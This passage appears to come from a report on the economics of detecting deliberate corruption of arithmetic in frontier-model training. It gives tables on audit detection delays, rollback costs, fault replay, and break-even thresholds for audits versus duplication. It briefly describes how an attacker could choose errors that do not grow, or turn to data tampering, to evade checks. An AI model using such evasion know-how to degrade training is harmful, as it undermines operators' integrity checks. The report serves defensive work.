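With a random audit, D depends mainly on how often the attacker corrupts something. A 1% audit has a 95% chance of catching at least one corrupted unit after the attacker has corrupted about 300. The table uses this 95% point as the limit and assumes checkpoints every 1,000 steps and immediate audit results.

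| One corrupted unit in every | Steps until a likely catch | Checkpoints to keep | Most steps to repeat | GPU-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 300 | 2 | 2,000 | 240,000 |
| 10 steps | 3,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 480,000 |
| 100 steps | 30,000 | 31 | 31,000 | 3.7 million |
| 1,000 steps | 300,000 | 301 | 301,000 | 36 million |

In the last row, the operator could lose 30 times as much computing as the audit used. An audit running a week behind would add 140,000 steps, or 16.8 million GPU-hours, to the loss in every row. Saving checkpoints more often would hardly help in the lower rows, because the loss there comes almost entirely from the time before detection.

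Storing enough checkpoints is the easy part. At 12 bytes per weight, each one takes 4.8 terabytes, so 301 of them need about 1.4 petabytes. An operator could plausibly keep every checkpoint from the run, using 4.8 petabytes.

The operator can try to shorten the rollback by finding out when the corruption began. But replaying one group's work at a step requires the weights from that step. Unless another system saved the weights between checkpoints, the operator can generally get them only by rerunning training on the whole cluster. If only a few small errors got through, the operator may prefer to keep the weights, but the attacker may have chosen those errors to do harm that the loss doesn't measure.

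Tremodeux and colleagues find that imperfect checks can add far less overhead than duplication. In their model, a check with only a 20% chance of detecting a corruption at each step has a one-in-a-million chance of taking more than about 62 steps to find it. They justify the limit on D, the detection delay, by arguing that an accidental error grows as the calculation continues and becomes easier to see. An attacker can choose errors that don't grow, and then D may be as long as the run.

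### Why looking for a rare fault is so expensive

If a chip seldom fails, finding it by replaying the training until it fails again can take more computation than the training itself. Zheng and colleagues estimated this overhead for the older replay method, in which the operator doesn't know which machine is faulty or when it will fail again. If a fault appears in a fraction p of replays, the operator needs about 1/p replays on average to see it once. The last column applies their percentages to the hypothetical run.

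| How often the fault appears | Expected steps to replay | Share of a full run | GPU-hours in the hypothetical run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 1 | 0.029% | 35,000 |
| 1% of the time | 100 | 2.9% | 3.5 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 29% | 35 million |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 290% | 348 million |

The real costs at ByteDance were reportedly much higher. Even 10,000 replays would have only about a 63% chance of showing a fault that appears in 0.01% of replays, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 replays, or nearly nine full runs. By the same arithmetic, the rarest faults found would take about 29,000 full runs to detect.

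An audit avoids this extra computing because the fault doesn't have to happen again. The computing it needs depends on the share of the run it checks, regardless of how rarely the fault would recur.

Once a comparison has narrowed the fault to one group of machines, an operator can also retire the whole group. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, a group of 16 is 0.016% of the hardware. This removes a defective chip with little loss of capacity, but the operator won't learn whether someone tampered with it unless engineers examine the machines afterwards.

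### Against the cost of a lost run

Protection is worth its price if the loss it prevents is larger on average than its cost:

p × e × L > r

Here p is the chance of an attack that would otherwise succeed unnoticed, and e is the share of such attacks that the protection stops. L is the loss from a successful attack and r is the price of protection, both as multiples of the run's computing cost.

The table gives the smallest p at which each protection breaks even. It assumes that a 1% audit stops 90% of attacks and that duplication and triplication stop 99%. The smallest loss, 3% of the run's computing, is the earlier estimate of how much loss an attacker could hide in the ordinary variation between runs.

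| Protection | Loss of 3% of the run | Loss of the whole run | Loss of 10 times the run's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% audit | 37% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| Duplication | Never | Never | 10% |
| Triplication | Never | Never | 20% |

Duplication looks even worse if the operator already has an audit, because it would then stop only another 9% of attacks for 99% more computing. If a successful attack caused a loss of ten times the run's cost, duplication wouldn't be worth it even if an attack were certain. If the loss were 100 times the run's cost, it would be worth it only if the chance of an attack were above 11%. A government that considered the model vital to its security might still duplicate the run, but a company probably wouldn't.

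Only r is based on measurements, and the audit figures come from models much smaller than a frontier model. The other inputs are guesses. No frontier model is publicly known to have been secretly degraded through its arithmetic, so nobody can estimate p from past attacks. The 90% and 99% are assumptions, because no published study has tested the checks on a large cluster against an attacker who knows them. L depends on what the model is worth and what a delay would cost. The 3% estimate comes from a model with only 60 million weights and doesn't include targeted harm.

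Accidental faults strengthen the case for the checks that use less compute. The roughly 62 incidents expected in the hypothetical run would occur without any attacker, and most would cause no visible failure. AEGIS would use about a million GPU-hours at its production setting, less than the 1.2 million that would be lost if those incidents together wasted 1% of the run. Operators already accept larger losses from ordinary failures. According to reports that Tremodeux and colleagues collected, Llama 3's training was productive a little over 90% of the time, and one ByteDance job reached 97%.

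The guesses also depend on one another. An attacker who learns that a company audits its arithmetic may give up, which lowers p. They may instead tamper with the training data, which an audit can miss, so e falls too.
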